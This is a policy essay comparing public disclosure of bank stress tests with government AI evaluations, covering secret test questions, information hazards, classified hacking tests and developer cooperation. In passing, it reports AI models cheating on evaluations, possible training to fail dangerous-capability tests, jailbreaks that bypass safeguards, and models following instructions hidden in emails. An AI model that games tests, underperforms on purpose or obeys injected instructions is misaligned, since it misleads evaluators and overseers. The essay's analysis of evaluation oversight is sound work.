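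It is too early to know whether banks will game the new test, but Barr's prediction that public review would slow the test down has some early support. In February 2026 the Federal Reserve kept banks' existing capital buffers in place until it could consider public feedback, instead of updating them from that year's test. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, Barr (2026) called this the stagnation he had warned about. It may be a one-time delay caused by changing the system.

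### Secret questions in AI tests

The regulators could safely reveal their methods in 2009 because they were testing balance sheets from the end of 2008, which the banks could no longer change. An annual test gives banks time to prepare for the next round. Similarly, test questions published after an AI model is finished can't help that model, but developers can use them to prepare its successor.

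Tests are also easier to game in AI. A bank has to buy different assets, whereas a developer can train a model on the published answers. This may even happen by accident if the developer's training data includes web pages that contain the questions.

In tests of dangerous abilities, a developer may prefer a low score and could train its model to fail the known questions. It could also block particular jailbreaks without strengthening its safeguards overall. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with 30 publicly available jailbreaks, so a developer expecting the same test would know roughly what to block.

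Quarles's answer is less convincing here, because AISI and CAISI have no legal right to inspect a developer's training data, whereas bank examiners can inspect a bank's loans. The fairness argument for disclosure is also weaker, because a CAISI score doesn't automatically impose a legal requirement on anyone, so a developer has less claim to see every question in advance. That claim will be much stronger if governments begin to block releases because of test scores.

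Evaluators should therefore usually keep current questions secret, but they can publish nearly everything else, including the scoring rules, the settings and a few sample questions. They can also publish a dated list of tests before running them, which would let outsiders check a claim like CAISI's that it didn't choose its benchmarks to suit the results. A second evaluator could run the secret test independently. Evaluators can release retired questions if they are harmless, and anyone with enough computing power could then repeat the test on an open-weight model such as V4 Pro.

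Secret test questions may still leak. ARC-AGI-2's held-out set is only "semi-private" because a few outside parties may have seen it. CAISI ran V4 Pro itself on cloud servers, so it didn't have to send DeepSeek the questions, but testing a closed model usually means sending the questions to servers that the developer or its partners control. If an American developer kept the questions and trained on them, its next model would have an unfair advantage over Chinese competitors. There is no evidence that this has happened, but CAISI could reduce suspicion by explaining how it protects its questions when it tests closed models.

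## Information hazards: how a true finding can do harm

An accurate, widely believed test result can still do harm. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. For example, being told when a family will be out improves a burglar's chance of robbing the house only if the information is true.

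The philosopher Nick Bostrom lists about 30 kinds of information hazard but doesn't estimate how common or serious they are, or weigh them against the benefits of openness. So even if a test result is an information hazard, whether a government should publish it depends on what a hostile reader could do with it and what other readers would lose if it stayed secret.

### Bank runs

In a bank run, people's belief that a bank is weak causes it to fail. Banks lend money for years but let many depositors withdraw theirs at any time. A bank with $100 in loans and $92 in deposits is solvent, but if depositors demand $40 at once, it has to sell loans in a hurry and may get only 80 cents on the dollar. It must then sell $50 of loans to raise the $40, which leaves it insolvent, with $50 in loans and $52 in deposits. If the depositors had waited, the bank could have repaid all of them.

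Even a depositor who thinks a bank is sound may join a run on it, because the last people in the queue may get nothing. A mildly disappointing stress test result could therefore do great damage if it made each depositor expect the others to withdraw their money. Deposit insurance protects most households from this fear, but not the investors and companies that lend banks much larger sums.

Secrecy can cause panic too. *Should Banks' Stress Test Results be Disclosed* (Goldstein and Sapra, 2013) summarises the argument that panic spread in the financial crisis because investors couldn't tell solvent banks from insolvent ones. In that position, the safe choice is to withdraw from all of them.

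In *Should bank stress test results be public*, Keith Hennessey (2009), a former economic adviser to President George W. Bush, considered whether to release the results on the day in April 2009 that regulators gave them privately to the banks. He saw a small chance that release would cause a panic and a much larger chance that it would only make investors somewhat better informed. He leaned towards release, and thought policymakers easily overestimate how much control they have.

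Even a small chance of disaster can matter a great deal. A 2 percent chance of a panic that costs $500 billion is an expected loss of $10 billion, and the benefits of informing investors would have to be larger than that to justify publishing. No panic followed the 2009 release, but the Treasury's offer of capital had made one less likely.

Some economists think regulators should disclose more about individual banks in a crisis than in good times. In *Stress tests*, from Smith School of Business, finance professor Pierre Chaigneau argues that in good times depositors know that banks are healthy on average, so details about each bank could only start a run on the weakest. In a crisis, he argues, the regulator should reveal which banks are healthy and which are not.

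If people know that a regulator publishes results only when it expects a crisis, they will take publication as a sign that it expects one. Publishing every year avoids this signal. Schoenholtz and Stephen Cecchetti argue that anything short of full transparency risks instability.

### The Hirshleifer effect

Disclosure can also do harm without causing panic, by preventing people from insuring one another. Economists call this the Hirshleifer effect, after a 1971 paper by Jack Hirshleifer. For example, ten farmers might know that hail will destroy one farm's crop, worth $10,000, but not which farm's. They can agree to share the loss, so that each pays $1,000 for certain instead of risking $10,000. If a forecaster names the farm before they sign, the other nine have no reason to take part, and one farmer bears the whole loss. The forecast does only harm unless it lets that farmer harvest early.

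*Stress Tests and Information Disclosure* (Goldstein and Leitner, 2013) applies this idea to banks. In its model, a bank owns an asset and needs to end up with at least 1 unit of cash, perhaps to repay a debt. If it reaches that amount, it gains an extra r, such as future income it would otherwise lose. The asset's value is θ + ε, where θ is the part a regulator can predict and ε is luck that averages zero.

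The bank can keep the asset or sell it now to buyers who pay what they expect it to be worth. It sells if the price is at least 1, because that removes the risk of falling short. Otherwise it keeps the asset, because selling for less than 1 would guarantee failure.

Now suppose there are three banks, and only the regulator knows the predictable values of their assets. The table shows how many of them can sell for at least 1.

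| | Values | Average | Regulator stays silent | Regulator reveals only the weakest bank | Regulator publishes every value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal times | 0.5, 1.0, 1.8 | 1.1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Bad times | 0.2, 0.8, 1.6 | 0.87 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

In normal times, buyers who can't tell the banks apart offer each one the average, 1.1, and all three are safe. If the regulator publishes every value, the weakest bank can get only 0.5.

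In bad times, if the regulator reveals nothing, buyers offer only 0.87 and no bank is saved. If it publishes every value, only the strongest bank is saved. But if it reveals only the weakest bank, buyers will offer the other two 1.2, the average of 0.8 and 1.6, and both are safe. The strongest bank then sells its asset for less than it is worth. It accepts this because it doesn't know the asset's value and wants to avoid the risk of falling short.

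Goldstein and Leitner show that this pattern is general. If the banks' average value is at least 1, the regulator can stay silent. If it is lower, the regulator has to reveal something but should not reveal everything. It should give a good grade to all the strong banks and to some weak ones, chosen so that the group's average value is exactly 1.

To choose among the weak banks, the regulator divides the chance that each would fall short on its own by the help it needs to reach 1. Suppose the bank worth 0.8 has a 60 percent chance of falling short and needs 0.2, while the bank worth 0.2 has a 95 percent chance and needs 0.8. The results are 3 and about 1.2, so the bank worth 0.8 has priority.

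This uses 0.2 of the 0.6 that the strongest bank has to spare, and the remaining 0.4 is half of what the weakest bank needs. In the paper's version, buyers see the grade of a single bank and don't know which of the three it is. The regulator can therefore use up the 0.4 by giving the weakest bank a good grade half the time. Real regulators could hardly grade a bank at random, and the economists also study rules that involve no randomness.

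The argument for silence is weaker if banks know their own values. A bank that knows its asset is worth 1.8 will probably refuse to sell it for 1.1. Buyers will then expect any asset on offer to come from one of the other two banks, whose assets are worth 0.75 on average, so neither bank can sell for 1. Keeping the values secret then protects no bank, even in normal times, while publishing them all would let the two stronger banks sell for what their assets are worth.

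During the crisis, the Federal Reserve published the stress test results but not the names of the banks that borrowed from its special lending facilities. Goldstein and Leitner's model can explain why a regulator might disclose some information and withhold the rest, but it doesn't measure how large the Hirshleifer effect is in practice. They also point out that the evidence is hard to interpret because governments often combine disclosure with other help, as the US did in 2009.

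### Overreaction to public results

People may also rely too much on an official result. In 2002 the economists Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin published a model of why this happens. Suppose an investor estimates from her own research that a bank has $10 billion of capital, the official test result is $4 billion, and both figures are equally reliable. The best estimate is the average, $7 billion.

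But the investor also has to guess what other investors will do, and all of them have seen the official figure. In Morris and Shin's model, an investor who cares equally about being right and matching the others gives the official figure two-thirds of the weight, and so acts as if the bank had $6 billion. If the official figure is wrong, everyone errs in the same direction.

Goldstein and Sapra list four possible harms of publishing stress test results. Two are this overreaction and the Hirshleifer effect. Banks may also make short-sighted decisions to pass the test, and traders may do less research of their own, so supervisors can learn less from market prices. Flannery and colleagues looked for a decline in private research after the US releases and found none.

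Despite these harms, Goldstein and Sapra conclude that publishing the results is beneficial because it makes the financial system more stable. They recommend designing the tests and disclosing the results in ways that reduce the harms.

### How an AI result could help someone do harm

With AI, the main worry is that a result will help someone misuse a model. Bostrom distinguishes hazards partly by the kind of information that spreads. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea without the details. For example, learning that a nuclear bomb is possible makes it more likely that someone will succeed in building one. An attention hazard comes from pointing to something that is already public, which can help an adversary find the most effective of countless options.

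A criminal who wants help breaking into networks has to find a model that is good at hacking, rarely refuses and is easy to obtain. If it takes three days to try out one model, comparing ten takes a month. A government report that ranks all ten saves the criminal that month, and its ranking is probably more accurate. The danger is greater with open-weight models, because no company can close the criminal's account. However, many criminals may never read such reports, and may instead try a few popular models or ask each other for advice.

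A result may also reveal a weakness that the developer hasn't fixed. AISI found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it tested, so attackers learn almost nothing from hearing that one more system has them. The exact wording that defeats the safeguards would be a data hazard. Even a general remark about which subjects the safeguards cover poorly would show an attacker where to start.

Rival states may also read the results. Bostrom calls information that makes an adversary stronger an "enemy hazard". A foreign intelligence service can test any model on sale, so published scores for those models add little. But results for unreleased models could reveal how far ahead a developer is and what has just become possible.

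Publishing the test questions would spoil the test. On dangerous subjects, the questions themselves may also be hazardous, because a list written by experts shows which problems they consider most important.

### Which banking arguments apply to AI

A bank run has no close equivalent in AI. A bank can fail because people believe it is weak, but a report that wrongly says a model can build a working attack doesn't give the model that ability. A false alarm about a model is also easier to correct, because someone can retest the model and find it unchanged, whereas a bank ruined by a rumour may no longer exist. A developer may lose customers after a bad result, but much of that business will go to its rivals, so the public loses less than the company does.

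The Hirshleifer effect, in which revealing information about a risk makes it harder to insure against, applies only weakly to evaluation results. Published results could make it hard for a developer with poor safeguards to buy insurance against lawsuits. But the developer can strengthen its safeguards or delay a release, so publication can prevent harm as well as affect who pays for it.

Keeping customers ignorant also does more harm in AI than in the banking model. Investors who overpay for a weak bank's asset in that model can make up the loss on a strong bank's asset, but a hospital that unknowingly chooses the AI model most vulnerable to hijacking has no offsetting gain.

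People could overreact to a published result, but they have less reason to than a bank's lenders, who have to worry about what other lenders will do. A hospital can usually choose a model without matching other hospitals. Some managers may still follow an official score because nobody will blame them for doing so.

The worry about short-sighted behaviour applies fully, since developers can train models to do well on a known test. There is less sign that official results discourage independent testing, since two governments and a rival company assessed a single model, GLM-5.3.

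Publishing extra detail may also be safer for bank results than for AI results. A bank result does harm when many ordinary people react to it, and detailed methods can reassure them, as they did in 2009. With an AI result, the danger is that a few hostile people will use it, and extra detail may be just what they need.

### What a score adds to public knowledge

One argument for publishing is that learning that a model solved 57 percent of a set of hacking tasks doesn't teach anyone how to carry out an attack. This answers the worry about data hazards well, but a score can still be an idea hazard or an attention hazard. It is more useful to ask what a hostile reader learns from a result beyond what is already public. The last two findings in the table are hypothetical.

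| Finding | Already public | What a hostile reader gains |
|---|---|---|
| A common jailbreak got DeepSeek's most secure model to answer 94 percent of malicious requests | The model and the jailbreak | Very little |
| GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent at building attacks from known browser flaws | The model and the flaws, but no hacking results from its developer | A comparison with other models, which saves time |
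| A named model's answers about weapons are accurate | The model | Confidence in the answers |
| The full text of a new jailbreak | Nothing | A working method |

An official finding that a particular model is reliable on biological or chemical weapons would help novices judge whether to trust its answers. They can't easily tell a correct answer from a plausible mistake on their own, whereas someone who asks a model for attack code can often run it on a test computer to see whether it works.

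A score alone may therefore be more hazardous in biology than in hacking. CAISI's biology results for GLM-5.2 revealed less, because the testers hadn't checked whether the model's answers were correct.

Whether a result is the first of its kind also matters. Attackers and defenders both learned something new when AISI first reported that an AI model had completed one of its simulated network attacks. When AISI reported that a second model had done so, readers already knew it was possible.

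Defenders can gain from the same information. If a security team learns that a freely available model can take over small, weakly defended networks, it has a reason to strengthen its own. But attackers and defenders don't benefit equally, because thousands of organisations may have to act on the warning, while an attacker needs to find only one that hasn't.

### The classified tests ordered in June 2026

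The US government has chosen to keep its tests of the most advanced AI hacking abilities secret. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process for these abilities.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order published in the Federal Register, requires a process to measure models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides this in consultation with other officials. Developers of covered models can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

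The order requires agencies to share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", a phrase it doesn't define, and has no provision on sharing them with the public. The classified process covers only hacking, so the order itself doesn't stop CAISI from publishing results on biology, cheating or safeguards. However, officials reportedly told CAISI that month to pause all its public reports on AI models.

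The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. A government has reason to hide an asset's strengths from its rivals, but also to warn the people whom a new kind of attack would hurt. Classified tests help keep those strengths secret but make it harder to warn the people at risk.

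Secrecy lets the NSA base its tests on software flaws and hacking methods that it couldn't reveal in public. Developers also find it harder to train a model to score just below the threshold when they don't know the threshold or the questions. According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), the NSA is the only federal agency with the skills and staff to probe the top models for dangerous abilities.

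A consistent policy of secrecy can also avoid drawing attention to particular results. Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire, because an adversary may infer that the hidden information is valuable. The British government's attempt to ban *Spycatcher* in the 1980s turned a rather dull book into a bestseller. If an evaluator published most models' hacking results but withheld one, readers would guess that the model had done alarmingly well, whereas withholding all of them would reveal nothing about any particular model.

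Critics of the order have focused on oversight. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, accepts that few people would object to its cybersecurity measures on their own. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them down, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime", but the order states that it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing.

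VandeHei doesn't name his sources, so it is hard to judge how often such interventions happen. But if he is right, security concerns don't explain all of the secrecy. The details of a hacking test could help an attacker much more than knowing that the government had delayed a model.

The secrecy also hurts people who defend computer networks. The order tries to reduce the harm by creating a clearinghouse to find software flaws and distribute repairs, and by helping rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools. Defenders could benefit from both without seeing any assessment, but a hospital deciding how much to spend on security would still lack the government's best estimate of the threat.

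CAISI published hacking scores for Mythos Preview six weeks after the order. This would fit a policy of publishing scores for known models and saying nothing about unreleased ones, but the government hasn't announced such a policy.

### The cryptography announcements of December 2026

In December 2026 the US government and two AI companies told the public about a serious danger but withheld most of the details. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the internet's cryptography, the mathematical methods that keep data private and prove who sent a message.

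VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been privately telling the NSA and CAISI since the summer that they were making faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. Some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work, and the administration asked the companies to pause it. It is unclear whether all of them did.

The companies' joint statement gives away little that would help an attacker:

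| Disclosed | Withheld |
|---|---|
| The weaknesses exist and lie in the underlying mathematics | Which algorithms have them |
| AI companies found them while testing unreleased models | The methods, the exact dates and the models' names |
| The US government's newer post-quantum standards are unaffected | How much computing power an attack would need |
| There is no immediate threat to the public | When there might be one |

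Post-quantum standards are encryption methods designed to withstand quantum computers. They rest on different mathematics, so organisations can protect themselves by switching to them.

Anthropic had been much more open in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that its researchers had found with Mythos Preview, one on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and one on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing the details put nobody at immediate risk. The December findings, however, concerned cryptography that people rely on today.

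Even the short December statement carries an idea hazard. Rival states now know that AI can find such weaknesses, and can expect their own search to succeed. But it would have been hard to persuade thousands of organisations to replace their encryption quickly without giving them a reason.

A remedy was also ready before the bad news came out, as the Treasury's capital was in 2009. But this remedy is slower, because replacing encryption can take years, and it doesn't protect messages that someone has already intercepted and stored.

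Withholding the details makes the claims hard to check. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains how outsiders could check the July findings. They could test the attack on HAWK by running the code for a few hours and seeing whether it recovered the secret keys. The AES result was harder to check because even a computer-checked proof needs an expert to confirm that it proves the right statement.

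Outsiders can do neither with the December findings. But they have some indirect evidence that the companies take the weaknesses seriously, since both have moved up the replacement of their own encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027.

The lack of detail also caused confusion. On 2 December, three federal bodies including the NSA said the discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat. In a separate notice that day, the NSA called them "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. Both statements may be true, because a threat can be significant without being immediate, but readers had too little information to judge.

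Bitcoin owners had a particular problem because the currency relies on elliptic-curve mathematics to prove that an owner has authorised a payment, and the companies didn't say whether this mathematics was affected. According to The Rupture Brief, the price rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 on 5 December, but the gain had disappeared by mid-afternoon.

Like a bank, Bitcoin depends on confidence, so fear of a weakness can lower its price even if the weakness doesn't exist. If the companies had named the affected algorithms, they could have reassured everyone who uses the others, but they would also have shown attackers where to look.

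The companies and the administration seem to disagree about whether the research itself should continue. Anthropic and OpenAI cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Bostrom's paper contains an argument that a country well ahead of its enemies may be better off slowing down, because its discoveries eventually leak and its enemies catch up without doing the work.

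How much harm publication does depends largely on how soon others would find the weaknesses anyway. Two companies separately found weaknesses within a few months, which suggests that other capable laboratories could too. The companies did not say whether they found the same ones, which weakens this inference.

Neither company named the model that found the weaknesses. A bank or hospital deciding when to replace its encryption doesn't need the name, because it faces the same danger whichever model an attacker uses. The name would matter more to officials deciding whether the developer should release the model.

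## Reputational pressure on developers and their willingness to be tested

Publishing a test result can cost the developer money even if the result doesn't help attackers. Reputational pressure is the loss a developer expects from the chance that an evaluator will publish an adverse result about its model, and the developer feels it before anyone has run a test. If a developer sees a 20 percent chance of a result that would cost it $50 million in sales, its expected loss is $10 million.

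Some of that loss may be deserved, for example if customers leave because a model really does follow instructions hidden in emails. The loss is undeserved if the result is wrong, or if readers punish the developer far more than the fault warrants. Hennessey worried in 2009 about banks that were healthy enough to survive but would rank near the bottom of the published results. An adequate model could likewise rank last if the others tested were better.

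Developers can complain that a published result is wrong or too noisy, that the comparison with other models is unfair, or that publication discourages cooperation. Better testing can answer the first two complaints, but publication could discourage cooperation even if every result were accurate and fair.

### When a ranking is only noise

Suppose one model solves 35 of 50 tasks (70 percent) and another solves 37 (74 percent). A headline would probably report that the second model won. To check this, treat the tasks as random samples of all the tasks of that kind. The standard error of the difference, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is

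√(0.70 × 0.30 / 50 + 0.74 × 0.26 / 50) ≈ 0.09,

or about 9 percentage points. The gap is only 4 points. A 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −14 to +22, so the first model could easily be the better one. Two equally good models would differ by at least two tasks about three times in four.

If both models attempted the same 50 tasks, the evaluator can compare them task by task, which removes the chance that one model got easier tasks. Even then, a two-task lead is very weak evidence that the second model is better. At best, it solved every task the first did and two more, and two coin tosses land the same way half the time. With separate samples, each model would have to attempt nearly 1,000 tasks before a 4-point gap stood out from chance.

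The AISI cheating rates that The Next Web listed show the same problem on a larger scale. The 2.3-point gap between GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 is only about one standard error, so it doesn't establish which of the two cheats more. But the 6.3-point gap between GPT-5.4 and Claude Mythos Preview is about three standard errors. An evaluator could group models whose order might be due to chance, instead of ranking them individually.

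Running a faulty test more times won't correct it. One of AISI's hacking exercises was unsolvable, so failing it didn't show that a model lacked skill. Cheating can cause the opposite error, by giving a model credit for an answer it found on the web. AISI says the manual review behind its published results has so far caught all cheating, but it warns that such reviews may not keep up as models improve.

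### Test settings, effort and fair comparisons

A model's score also depends on its token budget, the limit testers usually set on how many tokens (small pieces of text) it can read and write. In a March 2026 post, the AI Security Institute (2026) reported that models succeed at more hacking tasks when this budget is larger.

A model's reported success rate also depends on how many attempts it gets. A model with a 30 percent chance of solving a task on each independent try has an 83 percent chance of solving it at least once in five tries. The two figures would produce very different headlines about the same model.

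Extra effort can even reverse a ranking. Suppose model A solves 60 percent of tasks on a small budget and 65 percent on a large one, while model B solves 50 and 75 percent. An evaluator could reasonably give both models the same number of tokens, the same amount of money or the settings each developer recommends, and these choices may rank the models differently. Government testers haven't settled all such questions. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) describes a list that includes both open questions and practices agreed on by evaluators from nine countries and the European Union.

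A developer has reason to object when a small testing budget makes its model look worse than it is at useful programming tasks. On tests of dangerous abilities, a small budget makes the model look safer than it is, and the developer may be happy to leave the error uncorrected.

A comparison can also be unfair because it leaves out some developers. AISI's table of cheating rates covers only OpenAI and Anthropic models, so Google, xAI and Meta got no bad publicity from it, whether or not their models cheat. If developers can stay out of such a table by not cooperating, publishing it penalises those that cooperate.

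Results also go out of date. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that companies frequently update their systems without giving outside evaluators access for a new assessment. A developer may then lose customers over a fault it has already fixed, or benefit from a good result that no longer applies. The evaluator can limit both problems by stating exactly which version it tested and when.

### Why disclosure can make banks less candid

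The concern that publishing results will make developers less cooperative has a parallel, argued in detail, in the debate over banks' confidential examination ratings. The ratings run from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) and go only to a bank's top management, according to the Philadelphia Fed's *Should Regulators Reveal Information About Banks*.

The economist Edward Prescott argued in *Should Bank Supervisors Disclose Information About Their Banks?* (2008) that disclosure would make it harder for supervisors to collect information. *The Costs and Benefits of Bank Supervisory Disclosure* (Prescott and Slivinski, 2009) explains why. Examiners can't see everything in a bank, so they rely partly on what it tells them. A bank that admits a problem already has to deal with the supervisor, and if the supervisor publishes what it learns, the bank also faces the market's reaction. This hardly matters to a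 healthy bank, but a weak one may hide the problem, and supervisors most need accurate information from weak banks.

Suppose a bank has a portfolio of bad loans. Dealing with the supervisor's demands would cost it $10 million. If it hides the loans, it has a 25 percent chance of being caught and having to pay a $60 million penalty on top of the $10 million. If the news becomes public, the market's reaction would cost it another $20 million. The table shows the bank's expected costs.

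| | Admit the problem | Hide the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor keeps findings secret | $10 million | $17.5 million |
| Supervisor publishes findings | $30 million | $22.5 million |

With publication, the bank does better by hiding. The supervisor could restore honesty by investigating enough to raise the chance of catching the bank above one in three, but Prescott's point is that this costs money.

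In *Let the Light Shine on Bank Supervisors' Examination Ratings* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024), Hamid Mehran and Chester Spatt object that Prescott leaves out the benefits of disclosure, such as investor pressure on badly run banks. They argue that if those benefits exist, the government should instead publish the ratings and raise the penalties for dishonesty. In the example, any penalty above $90 million would again make honesty cheaper than dishonesty.

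Mehran and Spatt also point out that recent leaks of supervisory information caused no runs. One leak indicated that 11 of 22 large banks had only a "fair" rating for operational risk and governance. But an unexpected leak can't show how candid banks would be if they knew every rating would become public.

Prescott and Slivinski don't apply their argument to the 2009 stress tests, which could reassure investors only if regulators released the results. Routine examinations are instead meant to protect the taxpayers who back deposit insurance. AI evaluations also vary in purpose, and secrecy is more useful when an evaluator is helping a developer find weaknesses before release than when it is measuring a finished product for buyers.

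### What developers can withhold

A US bank can't refuse an examination, so Prescott's concern is only about its candour. An AI developer that takes part voluntarily can withhold the whole model. It can also cooperate less in ways that attract less attention:

- **Delay.** The developer provides the model a few days before release, which leaves too little time for difficult tests.
- **Narrower access.** It allows a test of the finished product but doesn't provide a version with the safeguards off, or the model's written reasoning.
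- **Fewer subjects.** It accepts tests of hacking ability but not of cheating.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that developers already restrict evaluators' access to model details and demand extremely short turnaround times. Narrower access could also prevent embarrassing discoveries. For example, a developer that disliked AISI's July results on cheating could withhold its model's written reasoning next time.

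In another respect, Prescott's argument is weaker for AI, because evaluators who have the model can observe its behaviour themselves without relying on the developer's description. A developer's candour matters more for questions about training, internal incidents and whether the tested version is the one customers will use.

There seems to be no clear public case of a developer abandoning government testing because of a published result. After its July report on cheating, AISI published critical findings about an OpenAI model in September and an Anthropic model in October. The White House, rather than a developer, interrupted AISI's access in September. This record is mildly reassuring, but outsiders would probably not notice if a developer delayed or narrowed a test.

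### Publication terms and developers' positions

Public information about the testing agreements does not show whether a developer can stop a government from publishing a result, which is the most important question. The AI Safety Institute (2024), as AISI was then called, said it aimed to publish "a select portion" of its results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive and national security information. This allows AISI to publish results but does not commit it to publishing any particular one. The restriction on proprietary information could also cover a great deal if read broadly.

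The UK government has been equally cautious about access. In January 2026 it was asked in Parliament whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI their latest models before release, as Google DeepMind had with Gemini 3. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, replied that the government gives no "running commentary" on which models AISI can access, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He cited commercial and security sensitivities, and said AISI aims to publish results where these allow.

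In the United States, NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced the original agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, which covered access to major models before and after release. Axios describes the new and renegotiated agreements of May 2026 in similar terms and does not mention who must consent to publication. That month, according to Transformer, the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI without explanation. In August, Representative Ro Khanna (2026) wrote to the department asking it to explain the removal by 1 September.

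Developers have explained more about their arrangements with private evaluators. Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models. Anthropic said it wanted to be publicly accountable but couldn't share everything, because some information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of training, is commercially sensitive. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments, but according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic can require it to redact certain sensitive findings.

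OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September 2026 to give independent evaluators employee-level access as well. In November the company signed agreements with four outside assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge.

These positions suggest the two companies accept some public scrutiny but want to control the sensitive details. The statements concern private evaluators, though, and a company may be warier of a government, which could use a bad result to justify new rules. Redacting a training secret or a working jailbreak is reasonable, but redacting the conclusion that a safeguard failed is much harder to justify. Kalkar and colleagues argue that confidentiality rules shouldn't let companies suppress important findings.

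A developer can also use publication to its advantage. In *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, the AI Security Institute welcomed Anthropic and OpenAI sharing insights from their work with the institute. Prescott and Slivinski point out that bank ratings wouldn't stay secret if banks were free to reveal their own, so supervisors who want secrecy must also forbid banks from disclosing them. Similarly, if developers are free to publicise good government results, withholding results won't fully protect developers with bad ones.

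### Why open-weight developers have less leverage

Developers of open-weight models can't threaten to withhold them from testing once the weights are public. A developer's leverage therefore depends on how and when it releases a model.

| Model | Can a government test it without consent? | What the developer can still withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight, after release | Yes, on the government's own computers | Information about training and its online service |
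| Closed, after release | Partly, as an ordinary customer | Versions with safeguards off, internal records |
| Either kind, before release | No, unless a law requires access | The model itself |

CAISI could buy access to a closed American model after release, but the model's safeguards might block tests of dangerous abilities, and the developer might close the account.

This difference in leverage gives governments a reason to publish more about the companies that have the least power to retaliate. The resulting record may make open-weight models look worse than closed ones because evaluators can report on them freely. It may also discourage some developers from releasing weights, which could improve security in some cases, but evaluators shouldn't cause this by accident.

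### Replies to the complaint about cooperation

Mandatory access, such as the EU AI Office's power to demand a model, would remove the threat of refusal. Prescott's argument would still partly apply, because it is about banks that already have to undergo examinations. A developer could still interpret requests narrowly or volunteer as little as possible. The law would also need penalties for misleading the evaluator, as Mehran and Spatt propose for banks.

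A government can also give developers a reason to cooperate without requiring them to. NIST lists an agreement under which CAISI supports the evaluation of AI that federal agencies buy. A developer that wants to sell to those agencies could lose sales by refusing a test.

Regular publication would make bad results less shocking. The first company whose model is publicly reported to have a weakness may face a week of headlines, but if every major model gets a report, readers learn that weaknesses are common and can judge which ones are unusual. A fixed schedule also makes it harder to accuse the evaluator of timing a report to hurt someone. Regular publication would do little to reassure a developer that expects to come last every time, though that developer may well deserve the damage to its reputation.

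A right to comment and correct would reduce the number of mistaken results. Kalkar and colleagues propose a procedure for independent evaluators that a government could adapt:

1. The evaluator shows the developer its findings and the evidence behind them.
2. The developer has a defined period to fix the problem or dispute the finding with reasons.
3. The evaluator retests any fix and checks whether it caused new problems.
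4. A panel of evaluators who had no part in the original work considers technical disputes.
5. Any disagreement that remains stays visible in the record.

A developer might notice that the testers used the wrong settings or that a task had no solution. Its comments couldn't remove the noise from a 50-task test, but it could insist that the report state the uncertainty. Publishing developers' replies would also make it obvious when a developer hadn't replied. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* found no specific and proportionate public response from the company for 154 of 179 significant findings.

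A developer's right to comment on a report must not become a right to veto it. An evaluator that depends on voluntary access may be tempted to soften its wording during the comment period to keep the developer happy. A firm deadline and a published list of changes would let readers see whether the developer had corrected errors or only negotiated a more favorable report.

### Publishing a refusal

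Governments could also publish when a developer refuses a test. At present, refusing may not hurt a developer's reputation. Suppose a developer expects to lose $10 million from a published result that names it, and values the free expert testing at $4 million. Accepting the test would cost it a net $6 million, so it would refuse. If a published refusal would cost it $8 million in lost trust, it would do better to accept.

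The entry would need more detail than "refused", because a developer can agree to a test and then provide the model too late. The evaluator should record what it asked for, what it received, and when. Kalkar and colleagues recommend that reports state what evaluators couldn't assess because a company withheld information. They would also allow "insufficient evidence" as a formal finding, so that a company couldn't improve its result by withholding access.

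Readers might still think badly of a developer that had a good reason for not giving access. When AISI lost access in September, a register that recorded only "access refused" would have made the companies look responsible for the White House's decision. Developers should be able to add their reasons, and the evaluator should distinguish refusals from delays, security restrictions and cases where it never requested access.

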